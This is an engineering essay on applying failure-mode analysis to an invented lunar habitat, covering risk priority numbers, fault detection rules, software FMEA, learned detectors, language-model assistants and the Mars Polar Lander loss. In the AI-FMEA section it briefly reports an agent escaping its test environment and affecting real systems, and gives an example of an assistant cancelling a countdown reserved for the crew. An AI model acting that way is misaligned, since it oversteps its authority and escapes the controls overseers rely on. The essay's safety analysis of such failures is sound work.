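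*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) lists several other defects. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, so 88 percent of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. Some scores, such as 60, 72 and 120, can each result from 24 combinations with very different severities. A one-point increase in severity adds 64 to the score when the other two ratings are both 8, but only 1 when they are both 1. The method also gives all three factors equal weight.

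The ratings are not independent either. Lindsey, who does use RPNs, gives the example of a failure rated as having a major impact and a low but real likelihood, yet certain to be detected and then prevented or mitigated. These ratings conflict, because a failure certain to be prevented cannot have a real likelihood, and one certain to be mitigated should not have a major impact. Lindsey's analysts have to resolve such conflicts before multiplying the ratings.

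Several replacements have been popular:

- **Adding the ratings.** The international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, included this alternative in 2018 for ratings on logarithmic scales. If each step on a scale stands for the same multiple, adding the ranks amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The hatch then scores 13 and the display 11. But a fatal failure rated 9, 1 and 1 would still score 11, below a nuisance rated 3, 5 and 4.
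- **Raising a number to the power of each rating.** This separates severe failures more clearly and allows a weight for each factor. Scores can run to about 177,000, which Ciani and colleagues consider very difficult to interpret.
- **Using five levels instead of ten.** Experts can seldom distinguish ten levels of severity anyway. The shorter scale produces fewer duplicates but keeps the other defects.
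- **Working with words.** In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (2001), Franceschini and Galetto rank failures from qualitative ratings without first converting them into numbers. "Fuzzy" methods also start from verbal judgements, but Ciani and colleagues warn that they can need hundreds of if-then rules from experts.
- **Looking up the priority in a table.** The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the RPN with a table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity.

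Ciani and colleagues find that none of the formulas they compare removes every defect without adding others, and they defend the classical risk priority number (RPN) as still suitable in many real cases. That may be right for their test case, planning the maintenance of a train's air conditioning. For a crewed spacecraft, the choice of formula matters less than whether engineers must address a severe failure regardless of its score.

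Both space documents have such a rule. When ECSS analysts assess a procedure, they multiply three ratings, each from 1 to 4, and treat a step as critical if the product reaches 12. A severity of 3 or more also makes a step critical on its own, as does the worst rating for probability or detection. Lindsey uses the RPN to prioritize corrective work but selects critical items by the type of failure.

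Goddard would give the hatch drive a severity of 4 out of 5, because its failure could prevent the crew from dealing with a deadly hazard. Its probability of 2.6×10⁻³ gets a likelihood of 1, and a detection and prevention rating of 3 seems reasonable. The resulting RPN is 12 out of a possible 125, which looks low, whereas the ECSS number is 12 out of 16. The drive is a critical item under both methods only because Goddard does not rely on the score.

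Another feature of Goddard's scale would be poorly suited to a crewed habitat. Lindsey classes a failure mode as "noncredible" if its probability is 0.001 or less and gives it a likelihood rating of zero, which makes the RPN zero too. This conveniently shortens the worksheet for a science satellite, but if a habitat had 100 independent failure modes with a probability of 0.0009 each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 9 percent.

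### Critical items

The critical items list contains the parts that need special attention until the end of the mission. When a project does not estimate probabilities, ECSS puts an item on the list if it has a catastrophic failure mode, or a single-point failure whose consequence is at least major. At Goddard, a critical item is one whose failure could cause death, serious injury, or loss of the mission or a major objective, or could disable a protection against a deadly hazard.

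Lindsey lists single-point failures separately from critical items. Every single-point failure is critical, but a critical item may have a backup. The two lists help managers because a full FMECA of a spacecraft is too long for most of them to read.

Each entry needs a retention rationale, which is an argument for keeping a part that could do so much harm. *MIL-STD-1629A* requires the rationale to cover four subjects: design features that make the failure less likely, tests that would reveal it, inspections, and the history of this design or a similar one. For the hatch drive, the entry might read as follows:

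- **Why keep it:** A second drive would add mass and another motor that could close the hatch without a command. The crew can also shut the hatch by hand.
- **Design:** The motor is strong enough to close the hatch with twice the normal friction.
- **Tests:** The manufacturer runs each drive through 10,000 closures, and the crew test it weekly.
- **Inspection:** A technician checks the gearbox lubricant before launch.
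- **History:** None on the Moon.

The last line, the retention rationale, is the weakest, and the list should make that clear. It can easily become a formality because the project has usually decided to keep the part before anyone writes the rationale.

### From the worksheet to FDIR rules

Engineers can get most of what they need to write FDIR logic from the detection column, which gives the symptom to monitor, and the compensation column, which gives the response. ECSS requires the analysis to list these symptoms during preliminary design, with the exact name of each sensor channel if the design is far enough along. During detailed design, the analyst checks that the responses work and identifies any unmonitored failure modes.

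A single symptom is seldom enough to identify a failure. *MIL-STD-1629A* notes that different failures can look the same to an operator, and this is also true for software. If the hatch position still reads "open" after a command to close, either the drive or the position sensor may have failed. The engineer therefore compares all the rows that share a symptom and looks for a measurement that distinguishes the failures, such as motor current for the hatch.

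| Position five seconds after the command | Motor current | Likely failure | FDIR response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" | None | Broken winding or lost power | Switch to the other power supply and try once more. |
| "Open" | High | Seized gearbox or something in the way | Reverse briefly and try once more. |
| "Open" | Normal | Stuck position sensor | Check the separate sensor on the seal. |
| "Closed", but the seal sensor disagrees | Normal, then high | Something caught in the seal | Reopen slightly and try once more. |

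If the hatch is still unsealed after the response, the controller prompts the crew to shut it by hand. The table works only if the sensors are independent. A checklist in the ECSS standard includes the case of one sensor used for both control and monitoring, because its failure would give the controller false data and hide the resulting error.

Every rule also has to be fast enough:

time to detect + time to isolate + time to recover < time to effect

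ECSS requires analysts to identify every failure that breaks this condition and recommend a correction. In the large leak, a sleeping crew had only about 12 seconds to spare when they shut the hatch by hand. If the controller made two ten-second attempts to close the hatch before waking them, the crew would finish about eight seconds too late. The rule must therefore require the controller to sound the alarm first and try to close the hatch while the crew are getting up.

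Some failures cause harm before any software rule can act. If the hatch closes without a command, it might reach someone's arm within half a second. A controller that checks the hatch's position once a second cannot prevent the injury. The safeguard has to be in the hardware, such as a switch that keeps power from the motor until a separate signal enables it.

The information also flows back into the FMECA, since a good FDIR rule improves a failure's detection and prevention rating. That rating is provisional until someone has tested the rule, and Lindsey recommends marking the row accordingly.

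### Hardware-software interaction analysis

An FMEA row may list "software switches to the other power supply" as a compensating provision even though nobody has told the programmers to implement the switch. Hardware-software interaction analysis checks for such gaps. ECSS requires this analysis alongside the FMEA for every hardware failure that can interact with the software.

For each hardware failure mode, the analyst records the symptom that triggers the software, the action the software takes, and the effect on the equipment. The form has spaces beside the trigger and the action for the corresponding software requirement numbers. An empty space means that the FMEA depends on behaviour that no one has specified.

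The accompanying checklist covers whether the software can detect the failure, whether it responds, how many failures the design can tolerate, and whether the crew get a signal if they have to act. Two of its questions concern harm from the response itself: whether the software can overstress the hardware or cause another failure, and whether the failure and the software's logic together can disturb other functions.

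These questions expose a problem with the habitat's hatch. Suppose that a loose cable blocks it and the programmers have made the controller keep trying. The motor keeps pushing against the cable until its winding overheats and breaks. The crew could have cleared the cable in seconds, but now they have a failed motor as well. If the repeated surges of current also pull down the supply voltage, the controller may restart during the leak. Both the FMEA of the motor and a review of the code could miss this, because the motor behaves as a blocked motor normally does and the code does what its programmers intended. The remedy is to limit the controller to one more attempt, as in the table above.

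Engineers give special attention to software-controlled backup equipment in this analysis. It is most useful in preliminary design, when they can still change the software requirements, and they repeat it later to verify those requirements. Its main limit is that each form starts with a hardware failure, so it does not cover software that behaves incorrectly while the hardware is working.

### FMEA of conventional software

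Software does not wear out. Topic 8.05 of NASA's Software Engineering Handbook describes it as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)". A defect is present from the day someone writes it and takes effect when the right conditions arise, so a line of code has no meaningful failure rate λ. ECSS therefore allows only a functional FMEA for software, which does not require the analyst to predict which line is at fault.

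The handbook's procedure follows the hardware method, with software components in place of parts. The team divides the program into components, draws how they connect, and agrees on ground rules. One sample set of rules treats two simultaneous component failures as credible when the hazard is catastrophic, but only one when it is less severe. That is stricter than the usual assumption of one failure at a time. The sample rules also exclude human error, which would be a poor choice for a habitat whose final safeguard is a crew member pushing a hatch. The team writes down every assumption, such as how fast data will arrive, so that other engineers can correct it.

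Two tables help the team find failure modes. The data table covers information that is missing, out of range, out of sequence, overwritten or wrong. The events table covers actions that halt, do not happen, follow the wrong logic or come at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Some rows for the invented hatch controller might be:

| Data or event | Fault | Effect | Detection and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
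| Pressure in module B | Missing | The controller cannot use module B's sensors to detect a leak. | The controller notices the gap and uses module A's reading while the hatch is open. |
| Pressure in module B | Out of sequence | An old, lower reading arrives late and looks like a sudden fall. | Each reading carries its time, and the controller discards late ones. |
| Leak threshold | Overwritten | The controller ignores a real leak or declares a false one. | The controller compares the threshold with a stored copy. |
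| Leak check | Halt | Nobody gets a warning, and the display may keep showing normal pressure. | A separate timer restarts the program and alerts the crew. |
| Close the hatch | Wrong order | The hatch moves before the countdown has begun. | A separate circuit withholds motor power until the countdown ends. |

Interfaces deserve particular attention because some researchers have found more problems there than anywhere else in software development. The handbook gives the example of a system that normally collects data from 40 sources in turn. During maintenance only 20 are active, so the system reads each one twice as often, and new data may overwrite old data before the program has processed it. Every component works as designed, and the fault appears only because the system has entered an unusual mode. A habitat would enter many such modes, for instance when the crew leave and half the equipment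 is dormant.

Under NASA's human-rating requirement *HR-39*, a crewed spacecraft must perform any function whose loss would be catastrophic without help from Earth. The accompanying guidance recommends using software FMEA and fault trees to find failure modes and design controls for these autonomous functions.

According to the handbook, the analysis is slow, tedious and largely manual, and its quality depends on the analyst's knowledge and on accurate documentation. Choosing when to do it is also difficult. Early in a project, the team has to guess at the lower-level components, and once it knows them, changing the requirements may be too expensive. NASA still sees the greatest benefit in the early stages, because even a wrong guess about a component can start a useful discussion about what it should do.

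The most serious drawback is that nobody can prove a list of failure modes is complete, and an incomplete list has questionable value. Conventional software at least has a specification that states the output for each input, but a learned component may not. The hatch controller's specification might require it to declare a leak when the pressure falls by more than 2 kPa in ten seconds, and the analyst can list the ways the program might break that rule. But if the rule itself is wrong, as it would be when the crew fill the airlock in an emergency, the hatch will close on a false alarm even if every row of the software FMEA is correct.

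## Failure modes of planners, learned models and language-model assistants

A planner, a leak detector or a language-model assistant can produce a harmful output even when its computer is working perfectly. An analyst can still write FMEA rows for these components by treating each kind of wrong output as a failure mode. The cause is a weakness in the component combined with a situation that exposes it. For example, a leak detector trained only on slow leaks may classify a fast one as normal. Like a defect in conventional software, the weakness is present from launch.

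Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts this idea into an equation for a model that has stopped learning. Such a model always gives the same output for the same input, so any randomness comes from the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The result depends as much on the model's surroundings as on the model. For example, a detector that errs only when the crew fill the airlock will fail more often in a habitat that uses its airlock more often.

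The hardware that runs this software does wear out. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of processors in medical scanners whose corrupted memory silently distorts image analysis. That failure belongs in the hardware FMEA, but a check that the computer is still running would not catch it, because its effect is a plausible wrong answer.

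### Planners and executives

NASA's Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for about two days in May 1999. Operators gave it goals instead of detailed commands. It had a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program, which compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed.

Remote Agent's executive stopped issuing commands within a day. The first sign was that Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine when the team expected, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999). In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues trace the fault to a deadlock, in which two parts of the program each waited for an event that only the other could provide.

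They had found the same pattern two years earlier in another part of the executive. A monitoring task checked for new events, found none and went to sleep. If an event arrived after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it. The deadlock that occurred in flight required such exact timing that more than 300 hours of system testing never triggered it. Engineers wrote a fix, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had been tested too little and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

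The rows below apply the main failure modes to the invented habitat.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Observable signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The planner assumes that the hatch closes in five seconds, but dust has slowed it to twenty. | Closures repeatedly finish later than planned. | The controller compares planned and measured times and warns the crew when they diverge. |
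| Missed deadline | The planner has too many options to search. | No plan arrives within the time limit. | A prepared response starts when the limit expires. |
| Deadlock | Two tasks wait for each other. | An expected command does not arrive, although the program is running. | A separate timer checks for progress and restarts the executive. |
| Conflicting goals | One task holds the hatch open for a delivery while another tries to close it. | The hatch receives opposing commands, or one task keeps waiting. | The leak response takes priority over every other task. |

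*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program that all relied on explicit models of the spacecraft. If the models share an error, all three programs can be wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Missed deadlines are more dangerous in the habitat than they were on Deep Space 1. Bernard and colleagues describe how Remote Agent could keep the probe idle in a safe configuration while the planner produced a new plan. A habitat with a five-centimetre hole has no safe configuration to wait in, so it needs the prepared response.

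Controls can add failure modes. To prevent conflicts, Remote Agent required a task to lock a condition, such as "camera on", before trying to achieve it. Havelund and colleagues found that an interruption at the wrong moment could end a task without releasing its lock. In the habitat, a lock that remained after a delivery had finished could keep the leak response from closing the hatch.

### Learned perception and diagnosis

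A learned detector can report a fault that does not exist or miss one that does. It can also attach the wrong confidence to its answer, which matters if the controller acts only when confidence exceeds a threshold.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Observable signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A harmless event resembles a fault in the training data. | Other kinds of sensor show nothing unusual. | The controller seeks confirmation from a different measurement. |
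| False negative | The training data contained few examples of the fault. | A reading crosses a fixed limit while the detector reports "normal". | A separate alarm monitors the fixed limit. |
| Miscalibration | Training improved the answers without checking the stated confidence. | Answers given with 99 percent confidence are wrong far more than 1 percent of the time. | Engineers recalibrate the model, and it passes uncertain cases to a person. |
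| Distribution shift | The crew, equipment or surroundings differ from those in the training data. | Inputs drift away from the training data, or errors rise on a fixed set of test cases. | The controller switches to a more conservative rule until engineers have re-evaluated the model. |

Even a very low false-positive rate can be too high for a detector that runs continuously. A detector that makes one decision a second makes about 15.8 million in six months. If one in a million were a false positive, the crew would have about 16 false alarms.

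The severity of an error depends on what the model mistakes for what. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, wrote an FMEA worksheet for a car's sign-reading system, with eight failure modes that range from misclassification to a blocked camera. They then ranked individual misclassifications. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 could cause a serious accident, whereas confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing poses no danger. They multiplied the frequency of each error by a severity score of 0, 1 or 10. The choice of 10 is a judgement, but the weighting at least keeps harmless errors from counting as much as dangerous ones. For the habitat, mistaking a leak in module A for one in module B would need the top score.

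*Space AI* (2025) recommends that onboard systems handle frequent, well-understood anomalies and refer ambiguous ones to the ground. This is sensible when the spacecraft can wait for an answer, but difficult when an anomaly is both ambiguous and urgent, as with a suspected large leak.

### Language-model assistants

A language model can produce instructions for a situation that no procedure covers. This is useful when the instructions are correct, but incorrect ones may look just as professional.

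| Failure mode | Possible cause | Observable signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented procedure | No document covers the case, and the model fills the gap. | The steps match no approved procedure. | The display shows the approved text with its revision number, and marks anything else as a suggestion. |
| Unsupported diagnosis | The telemetry is incomplete, and the model produces a familiar explanation. | The diagnosis does not account for the readings, or changes when someone repeats the question. | Each claim must cite a reading, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer. |
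| Wrong tool call | The model selects the wrong command, or the right command for the wrong module. | The target of the command differs from the crew's request. | Separate software checks the target and the assistant's permissions before anything moves. |
| Persuasive error | The model writes a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer. | The text may give no sign, but a check against the original data disagrees. | A person or program checks the evidence independently before a consequential action. |

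Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example that would be easy to miss in an ordinary FMEA. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own, so the FMEA row has to cover the whole path from the document store to the technician's action.

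An error in text can also become an action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis) can lead to an incorrect tool call and affect later steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another chain, in which a tool fails, the model reasons badly while trying to recover, and the agent enters an endless loop. A fixed limit on the number of attempts would end the loop, whatever started it. An analyst who listed each of these failures in a separate row of the FMEA table could miss how one leads to the next.

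A tool call can fail for several reasons, each with its own remedy. If the assistant asks the controller to close a valve and nothing happens, the assistant may have named a valve that does not exist, or the controller may have been offline. To separate these cases, the diagnostic checklist in *AgentRx* (2026) includes questions about whether there was an explicit connection error and whether the command was malformed. The controller may also have returned a garbled reply that the assistant treated as success. *AgentDoG* (2026) lists such uncritical trust in a tool's output as a separate failure mode.

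Persuasive error is the hardest of the four to detect, and its effect depends on how much the crew rely on the assistant. Pan and colleagues warn that a model may compose its reasoning after reaching a conclusion, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the conclusion is correct. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, which makes sense because the same reasoning could give a wrong answer during the next emergency.

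### AI-FMEA and other taxonomies

Pan and colleagues organise these failures into an "AI-FMEA" with four diagnostic levels. The habitat examples are additions.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example in the habitat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a tool gives a bad result. | The detector classifies a leak as normal air use. |
| 2. Operational loop | The system skips a check, uses old information or does not stop. | The controller keeps driving a blocked hatch. |
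| 3. Agentic conduct | An action exceeds the system's authority or breaks a safety rule. | The assistant cancels a countdown that only the crew may cancel. |
| 4. Network and governance | Several AI components mislead one another, or the arrangements for overseeing them are weak. | The planner and the assistant both rely on the same faulty summary. |

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems. The incident also exposed weak oversight of the test. An analyst who stopped at the first level would fix the network path and leave the agent's excessive permissions in place.

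Their summary table lists twelve failure modes with causes, detection signals and controls. It has no columns for effects or severity, so it works best as a checklist alongside an FHA. The framework also considers a system reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the question to a person. That is right for an assistant diagnosing a faulty pump, but a hatch controller that did the same during a large leak would fail to perform a must-work function.

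*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) presents a more detailed taxonomy of 65 failure types, based on 1,593 failure records. Of these, 397 came from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers report and fix software problems. The most prominent failures differ between the two sources.

| Failure type | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
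|---|---|---|
| External tool or interface fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

An analyst who relied on research papers would probably spend too little time on interfaces. But the GitHub figures do not show that bad planning is rare, because a poor plan may go unnoticed, while a broken tool usually produces an error message that someone can report. Li and colleagues caution that their percentages describe the records, not how often agents fail. The GitHub search also ended in August 2025, and models have changed a great deal since then.

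The choice of taxonomy considerably affects what an analyst finds. When Li and colleagues compared their taxonomy with MAST, a 2025 list of 14 failure modes for teams of agents, 63 percent of the GitHub failures had no counterpart in MAST, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses only three groups: reasoning, control flow and action. An analyst cannot fill in the severity column for a habitat from any of these lists. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* does rate severity, but describes its ratings as illustrative judgements.

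### The dispute over failure probabilities

An FMECA also needs a probability for each failure mode. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the methods used to find these probabilities for hardware do not carry over to AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a particular cause and only a change to the design or its documentation removes them. Learned models add a further difficulty, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. A failure rate would therefore be hard to measure and would not reveal the flaw behind the failures.

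Khlaaf also objects to FMEA itself, because it examines components and can miss failures that emerge from the whole system. The alternative is a system-level risk assessment for a stated operating domain. For the habitat, that domain might specify the number of crew, the equipment and the range of temperatures. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to rely on FMEA alone, but a weaker reason to abandon it, since a functional FMEA can list wrong outputs and their effects without any failure rates.

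Civil aviation avoids assigning failure probabilities to conventional software and instead requires more rigorous development where a failure would have worse consequences. Pai expects regulators to require numbers as well for learned components, and proposes a way to derive them from the safety assessment.

The test case is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network examines 12 successive camera images, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. An earlier safety assessment had ranked a faulty warning as minor because the pilot also looks out for signs. Its fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it, set a limit for the network of 2×10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one per 5,000 operations.

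The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The budget allows p to be as high as about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5×10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000. Showing that the measured error rate is close enough to the true one would take about 26,400 independent test images.

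The independence assumption is doubtful because successive images show the same sign from almost the same place, so a network that misses a dirty sign once will probably miss it again. If the network always missed a sign in either all of its images or none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting a requirement if engineers verify the system with realistic, correlated images. That is reasonable as long as they test the whole system against the budget of 2×10⁻⁴, and not only single images against the limit of 0.1.

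The calculation also covers only missed signs. Pai includes false alarms in the fault tree but leaves their calculation to future work, and accepts that the requirements are too optimistic without it. This omission would be serious for the habitat, because its leak detector can be wrong every few seconds, whereas an aircraft passes only a few signs per flight. Suppose the detector judges one reading a second and declares a leak if at least six of 12 readings look like one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per reading, and again assuming independence, it would declare about four false leaks a day. To reduce that to one in six months, the rate would have to be about 0.03.

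Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, instead estimate during operation whether the model can be trusted. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated cars following a human-driven one, with a neural network that read speed-limit signs. A statistical method called SafeML compared each image with the training images for the sign the network had named. It measured how far the image's colour values would have to shift to match those of the training images, and flagged the image if a difference that large was very unlikely to arise by chance.

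A Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities, then combined SafeML's flag with the car's speed, its distance from the next car and the quality of its sensors. The network assigned a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

| Situation | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|
| No SafeML; the car appears to be within the speed limit | 42% | 4% |
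| SafeML flags the image; the car appears to be within the speed limit | 2% | 54% |

Without SafeML, the result was the same whether or not the network had read the sign correctly. When SafeML flagged an image, the car switched to a simpler form of cruise control even though its speed and distance looked normal. Two of the eight flagged images were false alarms, because the network had read those signs correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report that SafeML occasionally missed an unreliable image.

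These results show that the flag can change the car's behaviour, but not how much safer the car becomes. The experiment focused on images that the network had misread, so it does not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. The 54 percent figure depends on the probabilities built into the Bayesian network and is not a measured frequency of failure. The approach assumes that wrong answers tend to come from unusual inputs and that the car has a safe fallback.

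Both assumptions are questionable in the habitat. A real five-centimetre leak would look unusual because the training data would contain few or no such leaks. SafeML could then flag the detector as unreliable just when it had correctly detected a leak. If the fallback were to ignore the detector, the crew would lose their warning. A better fallback would be to sound the alarm at a fixed pressure limit, whatever the detector reports.

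Estimating a failure rate from experience also requires a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with tests of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). Comparable field records for AI agents do not yet exist, so analysts can use reported agent incidents to identify possible failure modes but not to estimate their rates.

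Khlaaf's argument is convincing against giving a learned model a constant failure rate λ and multiplying it by the mission length. It is weaker against estimating a probability of failure for a defined set of situations that engineers can sample. They could estimate the false-alarm rate of the habitat's leak detector from a few months of normal operation, but they would never have enough real leaks to estimate how often it misses one. The analysis should therefore assume that the detector can miss a leak, and should check that something else protects the crew.

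### Three rows for the habitat's leak detector

Suppose the invented habitat's designers replace the controller's simple pressure rule with a learned detector. The severities below are for the case where the crew does nothing that helps.

| Column | LD-01: False negative | LD-02: False positive | LD-03: Overconfidence after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Reports "no leak" during a large leak | Reports a leak when there is none | Gives 99 percent confidence to answers that are right 70 percent of the time |
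| Cause | The training data contained only small leaks. | A heater fails, and the cooling air loses pressure. | A new air-cleaning unit changes the normal pattern of readings. |
| Local effect | The controller neither sounds the alarm nor closes the hatch. | The controller starts to close the hatch. | The controller acts on weak evidence. |
| End effect | Both modules lose their air. | The hatch may injure someone or separate the crew. | The hatch may close needlessly. |
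| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Signal | Pressure falls below 95 kPa while the detector reports "no leak". | Temperature falls along with pressure. | Recorded confidence does not match later findings. |
| Control | A separate pressure switch sounds the alarm at 95 kPa. | The controller calculates the amount of air from both pressure and temperature. | The controller stops using the confidence value until engineers have recalibrated the detector. |
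| Probability | Not estimated, because there are too few real leaks | Measured in normal operation | Measured again after each change of equipment |

In the heater example, the detector could be wrong even if every sensor works correctly. If the air cools from 22 to 17 °C, the pressure falls by about 1.7 kPa although no air has escaped. A detector trained only on data from a cabin at a steady temperature could classify that drop as a slow leak.

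A project manager might suggest running a second copy of the detector as a backup for LD-01. The chance that both miss a leak is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the detector misses one leak in 100, two copies with the same readings will also miss one in 100, because both misclassify the same leaks. Only independent detectors would reduce that to one in 10,000. Giving each copy its own sensors would help if a sensor failed, but not with an unfamiliar leak, because the pressure falls almost equally in both modules while the hatch is open. The second copy does protect against a failed computer or corrupted memory, so the analyst can count it as a backup in those hardware rows but not in LD-01. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents that share a model also tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives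 a misleading result.

Different models can also share weaknesses if they learn from the same data. Gao and colleagues trained three neural networks of different designs on the same traffic signs and tested them on about 6,300 images. The networks made 45, 20 and 17 severe errors. If those errors were independent, the expected number of images on which two networks both made a severe error would be less than one. But a majority vote among the three produced 17 severe errors, as many as the best network alone. Some of these may have come from the tie-break, which used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed. A vote that considered each network's confidence and past safety reduced the number to 11.

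The pressure switch is a better backup for the habitat because it does not depend on training data. With the five-centimetre hole, the pressure would fall to 95 kPa and trip the switch after about 16 seconds, close to the 15 seconds the FHA allows for confirming a leak. Filling the airlock in an emergency lowers the pressure to only about 96 kPa, which would not trip the switch by itself, but would if a heater had also failed and the cabin had cooled by five degrees. The switch should therefore wake the crew but not close the hatch.

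## Hazards that arise when nothing has failed

Every row of an FMEA starts with a broken part or a wrong output. But a spacecraft can also crash when every part meets its specification, because the specifications are incompatible. This is the most serious objection to failure-based analysis, and the loss of a Mars probe in 1999 shows how such a crash can happen.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander probably shut down its engines about 40 metres above the ground.

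Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings from any leg as a landing. JPL reconstructs the probable sequence as follows:

1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement made at least one sensor give a brief false signal. In tests these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings.
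2. The software recorded a landing but did not act on it, because it could not stop the engines until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.
3. The false signal ended, but the record of a landing remained.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. It found none and marked all three as healthy.
5. The software now had a healthy sensor, a recorded landing and permission to stop the engines, so it stopped them. The lander was falling at 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22.

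The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, although it had little doubt about this one. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister spacecraft twice under Mars-like conditions. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to have stopped the engines.

The sensors had not failed. False signals were normal for them, and engineers had seen one in a leg test on 16 June 1997. The software also met its written specification, but engineers had derived that specification incorrectly from the requirements for the whole lander. One of those requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until just above the surface. It was meant to protect against false signals but did not mention them, and engineers left it out of the software specification. Another requirement helped to create a new hazard by making the software start reading the sensors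 early. This was a sensible precaution to keep the computer's workload steady, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions.

The project had several chances to find the problem. Programmers reviewed the code two weeks after the leg test, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998, a test of the legs with the flight software missed the false signals because of a wiring error. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts included a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, but they concluded from the contractor's description of the software that it was safe.

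An engineer found the flaw by accident while testing the sister spacecraft. The engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early and released it at once, but the engines still shut down later in the test. Adding one line of code to clear the record before each new reading corrects the fault.

An FMEA could have given false reassurance here. In tests, the software had correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on, so an FMEA row for that failure would have listed a working safeguard. But *MIL-STD-1629A* also tells analysts to consider intermittent operation, and an analyst who traced a momentary signal through the software might have found the flaw.

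### Does FMEA solve the wrong problem?

Morris and Massie, who start their own method from a vehicle's functions, argue that using FMEA to find system hazards is a "type III" error. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed effect a type II error. In 1957 the statistician Allyn Kimball proposed a third kind, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. The argument has five steps:

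1. Managers need to know whether the system is safe.
2. Hazards can come from human error, design flaws and interactions in which nothing is faulty, as well as from failures.
3. FMEA is a tool for predicting the reliability of components. The analyst assumes that each component receives correct inputs and operates in a suitable environment, and that people assemble, maintain and operate it without mistakes.
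4. An analyst who relies on FMEA to find hazards is therefore answering a question about reliability instead of safety.
5. The answer may be detailed and correct, which gives managers false confidence. A type III error can therefore be more serious than an ordinary false alarm or omission.

Mars Polar Lander is good evidence for the second step. The third step is true of a narrow hardware FMEA but not of every kind. A process FMEA includes human error, and hardware-software interaction analysis covers some effects between components. Morris and Massie present the last step as a rule of thumb that depends on the project's resources and goals.

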